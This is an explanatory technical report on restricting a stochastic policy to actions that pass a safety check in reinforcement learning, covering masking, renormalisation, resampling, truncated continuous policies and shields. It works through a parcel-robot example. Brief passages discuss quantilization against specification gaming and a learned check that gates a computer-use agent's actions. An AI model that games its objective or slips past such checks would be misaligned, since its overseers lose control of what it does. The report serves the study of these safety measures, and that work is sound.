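# Restricting a policy to verified actions in sequential decision making

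## Policies, checks and active sets

An agent that makes decisions in sequence picks an action, reaches a new situation, and picks again. Chess programs, warehouse robots and software that operates a computer for its user all work this way. Many of these agents choose partly at random, drawing each action from the probabilities that a policy gives to the available actions. People who deploy such an agent often want to keep it from taking certain actions without rebuilding the policy. They commonly test actions before the agent carries them out and allow only those that pass. Most of the work on this comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. Researchers borrow heavily from control engineering and from formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification.

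The definitions use the example of a wheeled robot carrying a parcel along a corridor that ends in a flight of stairs going down. The squares of the corridor are numbered by their distance from the stairs, which are square 0. The parcel's destination is a desk beside square 1. The robot has four actions. *Forward* moves it one square, but because the floor is polished, one time in ten the robot slides two. *Creep* moves it exactly one square, *wait* leaves it where it is, and *open door* works only on square 5, where there is a door.

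The usual model for this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey and benchmark of methods with hard safety guarantees, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) write it as a tuple (S, A, T, r, γ). S is the set of states (here the squares) and A is the set of actions. T(s,a,s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, so T(2, forward, 1) = 0.9 and T(2, forward, 0) = 0.1. The reward r scores each step, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot reached its current square.

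A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state, and the base policy is the policy as it stands before anyone applies a constraint. A run, or trajectory, is a complete sequence of states and actions. From a fixed starting state its probability is a product over the steps:

P(run) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) · T(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Suppose the robot's base policy is the same on every square: *forward* 0.5, *creep* 0.3, *wait* 0.1, *open door* 0.1. Starting on square 4, the run in which it goes forward twice without sliding and then creeps to the desk has probability (0.5 × 0.9) × (0.5 × 0.9) × (0.3 × 1), or about 0.06.

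The check is a verification predicate φ(s,a) that returns 1 if action a passes in state s and 0 otherwise. On square 2, it returns the following.

| Action | Base probability | Outcome on square 2 | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| forward | 0.5 | square 1 (0.9) or the stairs (0.1) | 0 |
| creep | 0.3 | square 1 | 1 |
| wait | 0.1 | square 2 | 1 |
| open door | 0.1 | nothing, since there is no door | 0 |

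The active set A(s) contains the actions that the agent may take in state s. In this example, A(s) = {creep, wait}. The base policy assigns these two actions a total probability of 0.4, which is the normalising constant Z(s). It assigns the remaining 0.6 to actions the robot may no longer take.

A predicate on the current state and action works only if the state includes everything the rule depends on. In their university lecture *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, Alechina and Logan give the example of a hot-water tank whose valve wears out if it switches too fast. The valve must stay in position for at least three seconds after each opening or closing, so the water level alone does not determine whether the agent may close it now. The standard fix is to add the missing information to the state, here a record of when the valve last moved. Memory also matters when a rule tolerates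 a small amount of risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an action is acceptable only if the agent took the less risky option earlier.

### Active sets without a safety check

Rules unrelated to safety can also determine an active set, as the rules of chess do for *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. Its policy spreads probability over 4,672 conceivable chess moves, most of them illegal in any given position. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) explains that the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and renormalises the rest. Language models often use top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most probable next tokens (words or pieces of words), so the active set comes from the policy's own probabilities rather than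 an outside check.

Some active sets are design choices. *VAM* (2026), a study of chess-playing language models, restricts the model to a chosen subset of the legal moves to steer exploration during training. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) applies several restrictions to a storage system with lanes. One removes impossible moves, such as storing an item in a full lane. Others force the agent towards provably best moves or, where no proof exists, towards a reasonable heuristic.

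The term "active set" in this report is unrelated to its use in mathematical optimisation, where it means the set of constraints that hold with equality at a given point. "Active-set methods" in that field are algorithms that guess which constraints those are.

### Invalid actions and unsafe actions

The check rejected *open door* as invalid because the robot cannot do it on square 2. It also rejected *forward*, which is possible but unsafe, since one time in ten the robot will go down the stairs.

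Invalid actions are common in games. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give the examples of walking into a wall and buying an item without enough gold. Such actions can vastly outnumber the valid ones. In their test game, the agent must choose the square of the unit it wants to command, and usually only two of the 576 squares on the 24 by 24 map hold a unit it can use. A policy that chose squares uniformly would have a Z(s) of about 0.0035 for that part of the action alone.

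The environment usually ignores, blocks or penalizes an invalid action, and the agent wastes a turn. An unsafe action goes ahead, so only the check can keep the robot from falling down the stairs. The two checks also need different information. The current state is enough to determine whether there is a door to open, but deciding whether *forward* is safe requires predicting its outcome.

The literature often does not separate inapplicable actions from unsafe ones. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, call an action valid only if it is both applicable (its preconditions hold) and safe (it does not, for example, walk the agent into lava). In their dungeon games, the agent progresses by using *descend*, which is valid only when it stands on the stairs. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action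 Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write "infeasible" throughout and add in a footnote that it can also mean unsafe or unethical. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) describes masks as removing actions that are "irrelevant, unavailable or unsafe". Combining the categories has little effect on the algebra, which is the same in every case. It matters more for experiments, because a good result for "masking" may come entirely from games in which a mistake loses the player one turn.

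Zabounidis and colleagues stress that a valid action can still be a poor choice. For example, *wait* passes the check on every square, but a robot that always waits never delivers the parcel.

### Soundness

A safety check has to consider more than the next state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car must brake long before the edge, so a check that intervenes only when the next step would take it over is too late. The check therefore has to reject any action that leads to a state where nothing has gone wrong yet but the environment can force a violation whatever the agent does. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call such states dangerous. Under the check of Krasowski and colleagues, an action passes only if every state it might lead to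 is safe and still offers an action that passes. Their argument that whole runs stay safe depends on this requirement.

A check is sound if it never passes an unsafe action. In the notation of Krasowski and colleagues, the verified actions in a state are a subset of the truly safe ones, which are a subset of all actions. A sound check can still reject safe actions. One that rejects every action is sound but useless, so authors also ask for permissiveness, which means that the constraint should allow as much safe behaviour as possible.

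The verified set is usually smaller than the truly safe set, mainly because checks overestimate which states an action could lead to. A check must account for all of those states before it passes the action, but computing them exactly is often too slow, or impossible because nobody knows the system well enough. Designers therefore compute an over-approximation, a larger set that is certain to contain them. Suppose the robot never slides more than two squares, but its engineers can only guarantee that it never slides more than three. Their check must then reject *forward* on square 3, although the robot would at worst end up beside the desk. The set also shrinks when an agent has to act quickly, because it may have time to verify only one or two actions. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an agent confined to so few cannot learn properly because it never compares alternatives.

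The definition of "truly safe" is partly a choice. The check on square 2 used an absolute standard, which rules out any chance of a fall. Heck and colleagues point out that this standard can block most actions when almost every action carries some tiny risk. They study a looser standard, which requires the total probability of ever reaching a bad state to stay below a threshold.

Soundness also holds only relative to a model of the world. If the map leaves out the staircase, *forward* passes the check on every square, and the proof behind the check is still correct. Könighofer and colleagues state this limit prominently. A shield can guarantee that the agent never enters a state marked "collision", but not that a vision system has correctly classified the object ahead.

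Some checks are not meant to be sound. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes an agent that operates a computer and tests each action that would change something. The system asks a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text, whether the action should run now, yes or no. It blocks the action when the probability of "no" reaches a threshold, which the designers set using a sample of calibration cases. Raising the threshold blocks fewer good actions but lets more bad ones through. The check fits the definition of φ because it still outputs 0 or 1, although nobody has proved anything about it.

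### Where checks come from

Temporal logic adds operators such as "always" and "at the next step" to ordinary logic, so it can express rules about how events may unfold over time, such as the three-second rule for the valve. Software can turn such a rule into an automaton, a small machine that tracks whether the run so far has followed the rule, and combine it with a coarse, finite model of the environment. Model-checking techniques then work backwards from the violations to find every state in which the agent can no longer be sure of avoiding one. An action passes the check if it keeps the agent out of those states. The guarantee is strong, but according to Alechina and Logan, building the check takes time that is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best current tools can handle models with billions of states, but that real applications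 may need far more.

When states are continuous, such as a drone's position and speed, engineers tend to use reachability analysis to check an action. They compute a region that contains every state the drone could occupy over the next few moments if it took the action. The action passes if the region contains no unsafe states and a known controller can keep the drone safe indefinitely from any state it could end up in.

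In theorem proving, a symbolic proof, done once before the system runs, shows that an action is safe whenever a certain condition holds. The run-time check then only has to evaluate that condition. The survey by Krasowski and colleagues lists two studies by Fulton and Platzer that apply this method to adaptive cruise control. The proofs use differential dynamic logic, which handles systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion.

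The simplest source is a symbolic precondition of the kind that planning programs have used since the early 1970s. For example, to open a door, the agent must be next to a closed door. Checking a precondition is trivial if the agent has a list of facts about the world, but hard if it has only a camera image. Han and colleagues work on this problem with sudoku puzzles given to the agent as pictures. The precondition for writing a 1 in a cell is exact (no 1 already in the same row or column), but a neural network has to estimate from the picture which digits are where, so the mask is only as reliable as that estimate.

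### Early history

The idea is older than reinforcement learning with neural networks. Ramadge and Wonham (1989), in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, survey a theory they began publishing in 1982, now called supervisory control. A factory or a communication network produces a stream of events, and a supervisor watches the stream and disables some of the events that could come next. It cannot disable others, such as a machine breaking down. Their best-known example puts a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms with one-way doors, and the supervisor can shut every door but one. It must keep the two animals from ever being in the same room and make sure they can always return to where they started, while leaving them as much freedom as possible. In the solution, once the cat leaves its starting room, the supervisor shuts the mouse in until the cat returns, and it likewise shuts the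 cat in while the mouse is out.

Supervisory control theory aimed from the start to restrict a system as little as possible. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, recall that disabling every controllable event would often satisfy a specification trivially, so the theory needed a notion of the least restrictive supervisor.

Game-playing agents use a similar method, developed separately and with much less theory. AlphaZero and agents for StarCraft II and Dota 2 removed invalid actions before sampling. Dota 2 has 1,837,080 actions before any are removed. Huang and Ontañón found that the papers on these systems described this step in a few sentences, as an implementation detail, and that nobody had published a justification for it.

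Alshiekh and colleagues brought the formal tradition into reinforcement learning in a 2017 preprint, published at a conference in 2018. Bloem and others had earlier proposed attaching a "shield" to a finished system to enforce safety rules while it runs. Alshiekh and colleagues put a shield around an agent that was still learning, either to list the safe actions before the agent chose or to correct its choice afterwards. Others adopted the approach. A few years later, Krasowski and colleagues searched the literature and found 47 papers, out of 620, with hard guarantees during both learning and use. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents shielding as a canonical idea in the field.

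### Where the rejected probability goes

The original models in supervisory control contained no probabilities, so disabling an event only reduced the set of events that could occur. A policy is a probability distribution and has to sum to 1, so whoever removes an action must also decide where its probability should go, and the field is divided on this question.

On square 2 the policy puts probability 0.6 on rejected actions. Renormalising, as AlphaZero does, shares this among the remaining actions in proportion to their probabilities, giving *creep* 0.75 and *wait* 0.25. A shield that substitutes *wait* for every rejected choice gives *creep* 0.3 and *wait* 0.7. With the same policy and check, the robot therefore mostly creeps towards the desk under renormalisation but mostly stands still under the shield. A third approach conditions on the whole run, favouring actions from which the base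 policy is likely to finish without a violation. A fourth weights each action by its probability of being safe instead of giving a yes/no verdict, so *forward*, which is safe nine times in ten, keeps a good part of its probability.

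## Restricting the policy and renormalising it

The simplest way to deal with rejected probability is to delete it and scale up what is left. The constrained policy π′ is then

π′(a|s) = φ(s,a) π(a|s) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σ_b φ(s,b) π(b|s)

Multiplying by φ sets the probability of every rejected action to zero, and dividing by Z(s) makes the remaining probabilities sum to 1. Krasowski and colleagues define masking for discrete actions with this formula. It also describes constrained decoding, where the actions are tokens and a program blocks any next token that would make a language model's output violate a required grammar or data format.

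Suppose engineers have retrained the robot, and its base policy now assigns probability 0.5 to *forward*, 0.3 to *creep*, 0.15 to *wait* and 0.05 to *open door*. The robot is on square 5, next to the door, and there is a crate of glassware on square 3. *Forward* fails the check because the robot might slide into the crate, but the other three actions pass.

| Action | Base probability | φ | Constrained probability |
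|---|---|---|---|
| forward | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| creep | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| wait | 0.15 | 1 | 0.3 |
| open door | 0.05 | 1 | 0.1 |

Here Z(s) is 0.5, so the probability of each action that passes doubles. The result is the probability that the base policy picks that action, given that it picks one that passes.

The method is appealing largely because it needs only a policy and a check. It doesn't require a substitute action, a measure of distance between actions or a risk threshold. If every action passes, Z(s) is 1 and the policy doesn't change. Applying two checks in either order gives the same policy as applying both at once, because the intermediate normalising constant cancels.

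### How far the policy moves

Z(s) also cancels in the ratio of two surviving actions' probabilities, so π′(a|s)/π′(b|s) = π(a|s)/π(b|s). *Creep*, for example, is still twice as likely as *wait*. The restricted policy therefore keeps whatever the base policy has learned about the relative merits of the surviving actions. No other distribution on the active set preserves all these ratios, because preserving them requires multiplying every surviving probability by the same number k, and the results sum to 1 only if k = 1/Z(s).

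The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence gives a measure of the total change. For a distribution q and a reference distribution p it is

D(q‖p) = Σ q(a) ln( q(a)/p(a) )

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Now take any q that gives probability only to actions in the active set. On that set π equals Z(s) times π′, so

D(q‖π) = Σ q(a) ln( q(a) / (Z(s) π′(a|s)) ) = D(q‖π′) − ln Z(s)

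The last term does not depend on q. The term before it is never negative and is zero only when q is π′. Renormalising therefore gives the smallest possible divergence from the base policy, −ln Z(s), which is 0.69 nats for the robot. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, accordingly treats constrained decoding as a projection of the model's distribution onto the valid outputs.

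The order of the two distributions matters. D(π‖π′) is infinite because the base policy π gives *forward* a probability of 0.5 and the constrained policy π′ gives it zero. The divergence in this direction is infinite for every policy that obeys the check, so it cannot be used to rank them.

The next table compares renormalisation with three rules that replace *forward* whenever the base policy picks it. The last column shows the largest factor by which any action's probability grows.

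| Rule | creep | wait | open door | KL from base (nats) | Largest growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renormalise | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| Substitute a passing action at random | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 4.3 |
| Always substitute *creep* | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 2.7 |
| Always substitute *wait* | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 4.3 |

A small divergence limits how much average results can change in one step. Le uses Pinsker's inequality, which implies that the average of any score between 0 and 1 differs by at most √(D/2) between the two distributions. For the robot, this bound is 0.59. For a single renormalised choice, the exact limit is 1 − Z(s), or 0.5 here, because renormalising moves that much probability.

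The minimum-divergence result is persuasive only to the extent that KL divergence is a good measure of how close two policies are. KL divergence treats actions as unrelated labels, so it doesn't reflect that *creep* is a slower version of *forward*. An engineer might reasonably think that always substituting *creep* comes closest to the base policy's intended behaviour, although it scores worse in the table.

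The ratios may also not be worth keeping when Z(s) is small. If the base policy puts 0.99 on an action that the check rejects, the other actions share 0.01. The policy may have tried them so rarely during training that their order is close to arbitrary, and renormalising multiplies their probabilities by 100.

### Costs that the check does not cover

A check covers the dangers its designers thought of, and an agent can do other kinds of harm. Renormalisation limits how much worse these can get. No action's probability grows by more than a factor of 1/Z(s), so for any cost c(a) that is never negative,

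Σ π′(a|s) c(a) ≤ (1/Z(s)) Σ π(a|s) c(a)

Suppose opening the door lets in a draught that scatters papers, with a penalty of 10, and the other actions have no penalty. The expected penalty is 0.5 under the base policy and 1.0 under the constrained one. This doubling exactly reaches the limit because the whole penalty falls on an action that passes. No other rule can guarantee a smaller factor. If a rule keeps every surviving action's probability to at most k times its base value, summing over the active set gives 1 ≤ k·Z(s), so k is at least 1/Z(s).

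The same inequality underlies quantilization, Jessica Taylor's proposal for limiting how hard a system pursues a flawed objective. A quantilizer ranks actions by that objective and samples from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as human demonstrations. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that a quantilizer picks each action with at most 1/q times its base probability. Apart from how it handles ties and the action at the cut-off, a quantilizer is a renormalised policy whose check passes the top-scoring actions and whose Z is q.

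Carey also shows that such guarantees hold only if the hidden part of the reward, which the stated objective leaves out, has an upper limit. Without one, a rejected action might have had unlimited hidden benefits, and only the unmodified base distribution keeps a guarantee. If the robot's parcel contains urgent medicine, for example, removing *forward* loses a benefit that the cost inequality does not count. The inequality's bound is also a multiple of the base policy's own cost, so it is reassuring only when that policy does little harm.

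The experimental results are mixed. Carey built three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading rewards and trained quantilizers on human demonstrations. The quantilizers did better on the true objective than agents that maximised the misleading reward, but in two of the three tasks they did somewhat worse than plain imitation.

### Over many steps

The transition probabilities in a run are the same under both policies, so they cancel when the run's two probabilities are compared. For any run in which every action passes,

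P′(run) / P(run) = ∏ₜ 1/Z(sₜ)

A constraint that is mild at each step can therefore have a large effect over a run. If Z is 0.9 in every state, a run of 50 verified actions becomes 0.9⁻⁵⁰, or about 194, times as likely. With Z at 0.99 the factor is only 1.65, and with Z at 0.5 it is about 10¹⁵. The divergences at each step add up, reaching 5.3 nats over 50 steps at Z = 0.9.

The upper bound on harm also grows with the length of the run. If the base policy breaks something in one run in 10,000, the upper bound for the constrained policy at Z = 0.9 is nearly one run in 50. The actual increase can compound too when harm comes from a combination of actions. Suppose the door's motor burns out if the robot opens the door five times in a row. While the robot stays on square 5, the probability of that sequence is 0.05⁵ under the base policy, or about 3 in 10 million. Under the constrained policy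 it is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, which is 32 times as high.

If each step has a separate cost and the agent's actions do not affect later states, the expected cost of each step grows by a factor of at most 1/Z, and so does the total. At Z = 0.9, that factor is 1.11 instead of 194. Sequential decisions seldom meet the second condition. The robot's action, for example, determines which square it will be on next.

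When Z varies between states, runs that pass through states where the check often rejects actions gain the most probability. This is how the method differs from conditioning on the whole run.

A constraint can also change behaviour after the step at which it acts. Le made language models answer maths problems in a fixed data format with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. The decoder forced the models to write the reasoning field's name, which Le changed from "steps" to an instruction to reason step by step, keeping the output's structure the same. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 81% to 89%, while Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 61% to 48%.

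A forced token becomes part of the text the model continues from, just as a forced action puts a robot in a state it might not have reached by itself. So even the smallest possible change at each step can alter the outcome considerably. Le's main experiments always took the most probable permitted token, so they illustrate this mechanism but do not test the limits above, which assume random sampling.

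### Masking the logits

A neural-network policy usually produces a raw score, or logit, for each action. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

Setting the logit of each rejected action to minus infinity before the softmax applies the constraint. The exponential of each such logit is then zero, so the denominator sums over only the active set. Dividing the numerator and denominator by the original denominator gives the renormalised policy, π(a|s)/Z(s).

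The robot's logits could be the logarithms of its base probabilities, −0.69, −1.20, −1.90 and −3.00. With the first logit masked, the exponentials are 0, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Dividing by their sum, 0.5, gives the remaining actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

According to Huang and Ontañón, programmers usually use a large negative number such as −10⁸ instead of −∞. The two values give different results if no action passes verification. In Huang and Ontañón's example, four actions with equal logits each have probability 0.25, and masking one raises the others to 0.33 each. Masking also changes the gradients if the policy is still being trained.

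### Resampling until an action passes

The agent can get the same distribution without changing the logits by drawing an action from the base policy, checking it before carrying it out, and drawing again if the action fails the check. The probability of failing k times and then drawing a passing action a is (1 − Z(s))ᵏ π(a|s). Summing over all k ≥ 0 gives π(a|s)/Z(s).

The average number of draws is 1/Z(s), so the robot needs two. In Huang and Ontañón's strategy game, a policy that chose squares uniformly would need 288 draws on average to find a usable unit. The KL divergence is −ln Z(s), so the number of draws grows exponentially with it, as Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*.

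Masking has to check every action, whereas resampling checks only those it draws. This matters for language models, whose vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens. Special techniques make it feasible to check the whole vocabulary against some kinds of grammar, but they don't work for arbitrary checks. Resampling is fast when most of the probability passes, but it can be slower than masking if Z is smaller than one divided by the vocabulary size.

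Lipkin and colleagues use an adaptive version that deletes each rejected token before drawing again. Deleting a token leaves the ratios among the others unchanged, so the method samples exactly from the renormalised distribution. The expected number of rejections is the sum of π(a)/(π(a) + Z) over the rejected tokens. Deletion saves the most draws when a single rejected token holds most of the probability. If the only rejected token has probability 0.999, plain resampling needs 1,000 draws on average, but the adaptive version needs at most two.

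Calculating the limits above requires Z, which resampling does not compute. Lipkin and colleagues estimate it by running the loop a second time. For plain resampling, if n is the total number of rejections in both loops, 1/(n + 1) is an unbiased estimate of Z. They derive a similar formula for the adaptive version. They mainly use these estimates to correct for the difference between step-by-step and whole-run conditioning.

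An agent that has to act on time may need to limit the number of draws to M. All M draws then fail with probability (1 − Z)ᴹ, which is about 1 in 1,000 for the robot when M = 10. If the agent takes a fixed fallback action when this happens, its action distribution differs slightly from the renormalised one.

### Continuous actions

Many machines choose numbers, such as a speed or the thrust of a rotor, instead of picking from a list. The policy is then a probability density, most often a normal distribution, and Z(s) is an integral over the active set:

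Z(s) = ∫_A(s) π(a|s) da

The earlier derivations still hold with integrals in place of sums. In one dimension the integral is easy to compute. Suppose the robot draws its speed from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 metre per second and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the check permits speeds from 0 to 1. Z is the area under the curve between those limits, about 0.48. The truncated normal density is zero outside the limits and about 2.1 times the original density inside them.

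With several dimensions, this still works if the policy draws each number independently and the active set is a box, with fixed limits for each number. Z is then the product of the one-dimensional areas. Safety constraints often have other shapes. For example, a drone with two rotors rises according to the sum of their thrusts and tilts according to the difference, so the safe range for one thrust depends on the other. The integral over such a region generally has no formula, and the computation needed to integrate precisely by numerical methods grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

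An agent can draw actions without knowing Z by resampling until one passes. Hung, Sun and Hsieh (2025) build on this method in *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs*, but warn that it can get stuck when few draws pass. They expect this early in training, when a randomly initialised policy may barely overlap with the active set.

Besides samples, training algorithms usually need the log-probability of the chosen action, which is ln π(a|s) − ln Z(s). Some also use the policy's entropy, the average of −ln π′(a|s), which measures how spread out its choices are. Both depend on Z, which changes whenever training changes the policy.

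#### A first attempt at truncation

Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, tested truncation on convex active sets, which have no holes or dents. They drew actions with a random walk that stays inside the active set. Each step picks a random direction and draws a new point from the truncated distribution along the line through the current point in that direction. With N action dimensions, the agent uses the point reached after N³ steps as its action. During training, they treated Z as a constant because they could not calculate how it changed with the policy.

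They compared this with two other masks that do not renormalise the policy. The ray mask shrinks the whole action space towards the centre of the active set. The generator mask lets the policy choose from a box and uses a linear map to turn its choice into a permitted action. They also tested an unconstrained baseline and a method that substitutes a random permitted action. Every method used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard training algorithm. The table gives average returns after training; higher is better.

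| Method | Obstacle avoidance | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Two-legged walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Random substitute | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Truncated policy | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not run |

Truncation did far better than the baseline on the first three tasks, but its results on the two quadrotor tasks were close to those of the other constrained methods, including random substitution. The generator mask scored higher in obstacle avoidance, although results varied a lot between runs.

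On the walker, which has six action dimensions, truncation took about 170 times as long to compute as the baseline, so Stolz and colleagues left it out. The ray mask took only 2.7 times as long. They recommended the other two masks over truncation and suggested that treating Z as a constant might explain why agents learned slightly less well with truncation.

#### Estimating the normalising constant

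*Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2026) addressed both problems. To save time, its sampler resamples up to 100 times and uses the random walk only if every draw fails. In tests on 6,000 normal distributions truncated to random flat-sided regions in two to six dimensions, it avoided the very long waits that plain resampling sometimes caused and was typically much faster than the random walk alone.

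To estimate Z, they replace the active set with a box, which has an exact formula. A box inside the set underestimates Z, and a box enclosing the set overestimates it. They also tried a weighted average of the two estimates, which had the smallest typical error in every dimension they tested. The agent's actions still come from the true active set, so a poor estimate affects training but does not cause the agent to take a forbidden action.

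They then trained agents with PPO and with SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm that rewards entropy, on two obstacle-avoidance tasks and a quadrotor task. Agents that used the log-probability and entropy of the original, untruncated policy struggled or failed to learn obstacle avoidance. Agents that used the new estimates learned the two-dimensional version well but had lower returns in three dimensions. On the quadrotor, agents that used box-shaped active sets and the exact formulas were among the best with both algorithms. The one exception to the general pattern was PPO with a flat-sided active set on the quadrotor, where the original values did slightly better than the estimates.

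More accurate estimates of Z did not always produce better agents. The enclosing box gave the least accurate estimates above two dimensions, yet agents that used it often earned the highest returns. Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff attribute this to numerical instability when Z is very small, which an overestimate helps to avoid. The experiments are therefore good evidence for including Z in training, but weaker evidence for estimating it as precisely as possible. They also did not test the ray and generator masks, so it is unclear whether the improved truncation would now outperform those methods, which require less computation.

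For active sets with holes or separate parts, the same researchers propose covering the set with several non-overlapping boxes. The truncated policy is then a mixture in which each box's weight wᵢ is its share of Z. Their published entropy formula for this case mistakenly adds the boxes' entropies Hᵢ without weighting them. The correct expression is −Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ + Σ wᵢHᵢ. The error does not affect their training results, which did not use unions of boxes.

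Truncation has also done well where the active set is a fixed box. *Entropy Regularizing Activation* (2025) compared a truncated normal policy with the common alternative, which uses tanh to squash an unbounded normal sample into the permitted range. Training with SAC was significantly more stable under truncation across four difficult tasks with simulated dogs and humanoids. The limits in those tasks are the same in every state, so the comparison doesn't cover the hardest part of the problem, where the shape of the safe region changes as the agent moves.

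## Overriding rejected actions with a shield

The agent picks an action as usual, and the shield checks it and replaces it with a permitted one if it fails. Unlike renormalisation, a shield can work without the policy's probabilities. It can also avoid the hard-to-compute integral that renormalisation can involve when actions are continuous.

The policy can then be anything that outputs an action, such as a hand-written program, a neural network that reveals only its final choice, or a person with a joystick. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) describes a shield that filters a learner's actions from outside its update rule, so engineers are free to choose the learning algorithm. Könighofer and colleagues point out that the safety rule is also separate from the task. The robot's engineers could retrain it to deliver to another desk and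 keep the same shield if the corridor and the safety rule don't change.

A shield may also need less computation than masking, which has to check every action. The shield checks only the action the agent picked and needs one safe action in reserve. If a ready-made controller supplies that action, the computation needed to find it does not depend on the number of actions. Krasowski and colleagues consider this the only feasible option when an agent has too little time to compute its active set. A shield loses this advantage if it compares all the permitted actions before choosing a replacement, because it then has to find them all.

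### Pre-shields and post-shields

A shield that corrects the agent's choice is a post-shield. A pre-shield acts earlier and gives the agent a list of actions to choose from. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define both in terms of an action's risk, which is the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible. For a risk threshold δ,

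pre(s) = { a : risk(s,a) ≤ δ }

post(s,a) = a if risk(s,a) ≤ δ, and f(s,a) otherwise

The user chooses the function f, which supplies the replacement action. It could return a fixed action, such as braking. It could also return the least risky action, or the permitted action with the highest Q-value, which is the agent's estimate of the long-run reward from taking an action.

Listing the actions that a post-shield leaves unchanged turns it into a pre-shield. The reverse conversion accepts every action on the list and requires choosing an f for the rest, because the list does not determine f. For example, on square 5, a post-shield that replaces *forward* with *creep* and one that replaces it with *wait* both give the list {creep, wait, open door}, although the robot behaves quite differently under each.

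Pranger and Könighofer's software library offers both a pre-shield and a post-shield. The pre-shield gives the learning algorithm a mask, so it works only with algorithms that accept one. Könighofer and colleagues note that common algorithms, including PPO and deep Q-learning, have versions that accept masks. The post-shield works with any algorithm but can bias what the agent learns, because the reward may come from an action the agent did not choose.

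Pranger and Könighofer tested the pre-shield on a small grid with slippery tiles beside lava, using risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1%. The shielded agents had few accidents. An unshielded agent learned to reach the goal reasonably well but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. They did not test post-shields, so their results don't help in choosing f.

### A shield as a function on distributions

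Heck and colleagues use a more general definition. Their shield receives the probabilities from which the agent is about to draw, and it returns the probabilities from which the agent will actually draw. Formally, it is a function

shield: H × Δ(A) → Δ(A)

where Δ(A) is the set of all probability distributions over the actions and H is the set of histories. A history records the states and actions so far, together with the distribution from which the agent drew each action.

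In this framework, the classical shield of Alshiekh and colleagues, which aims at absolute safety, sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero and renormalises the rest. On square 5, it changes the probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 to 0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, as a mask does.

An action counts as safe here if it does not raise the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching a bad state. *Forward* raises this probability from 0 to 0.1, because the robot may slide into the crate. At least one action is always safe by this definition, even in a state where some risk is unavoidable. If the agent gives every safe action zero probability, the shield chooses among them uniformly.

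A pre-shield in this framework is a set of permitted distributions for each history. The conversions follow the same pattern as before:

pre(h) = { d : post(h,d) = d }

post(h,d) = d if d is in pre(h), and otherwise d restricted to the safe actions and renormalised

Heck and colleagues therefore include renormalisation in the definition and call it "projection", whereas Pranger and Könighofer leave the choice to the user. Krasowski and colleagues use "projection" only for moving to the nearest permitted action. The meaning of "shield" also varies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses it for masks on discrete actions and for projections on continuous ones.

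### When a shield and a mask differ

Many post-shields see only the action that the agent has drawn. Let ρ(a|s) be the probability that the replacement is a, given that the shield has rejected something. If f depends on the rejected action, ρ is an average over the rejected actions, weighted by how often the agent picks them. The robot then acts according to

q(a|s) = φ(s,a) π(a|s) + (1 − Z(s)) ρ(a|s) = Z(s) π′(a|s) + (1 − Z(s)) ρ(a|s)

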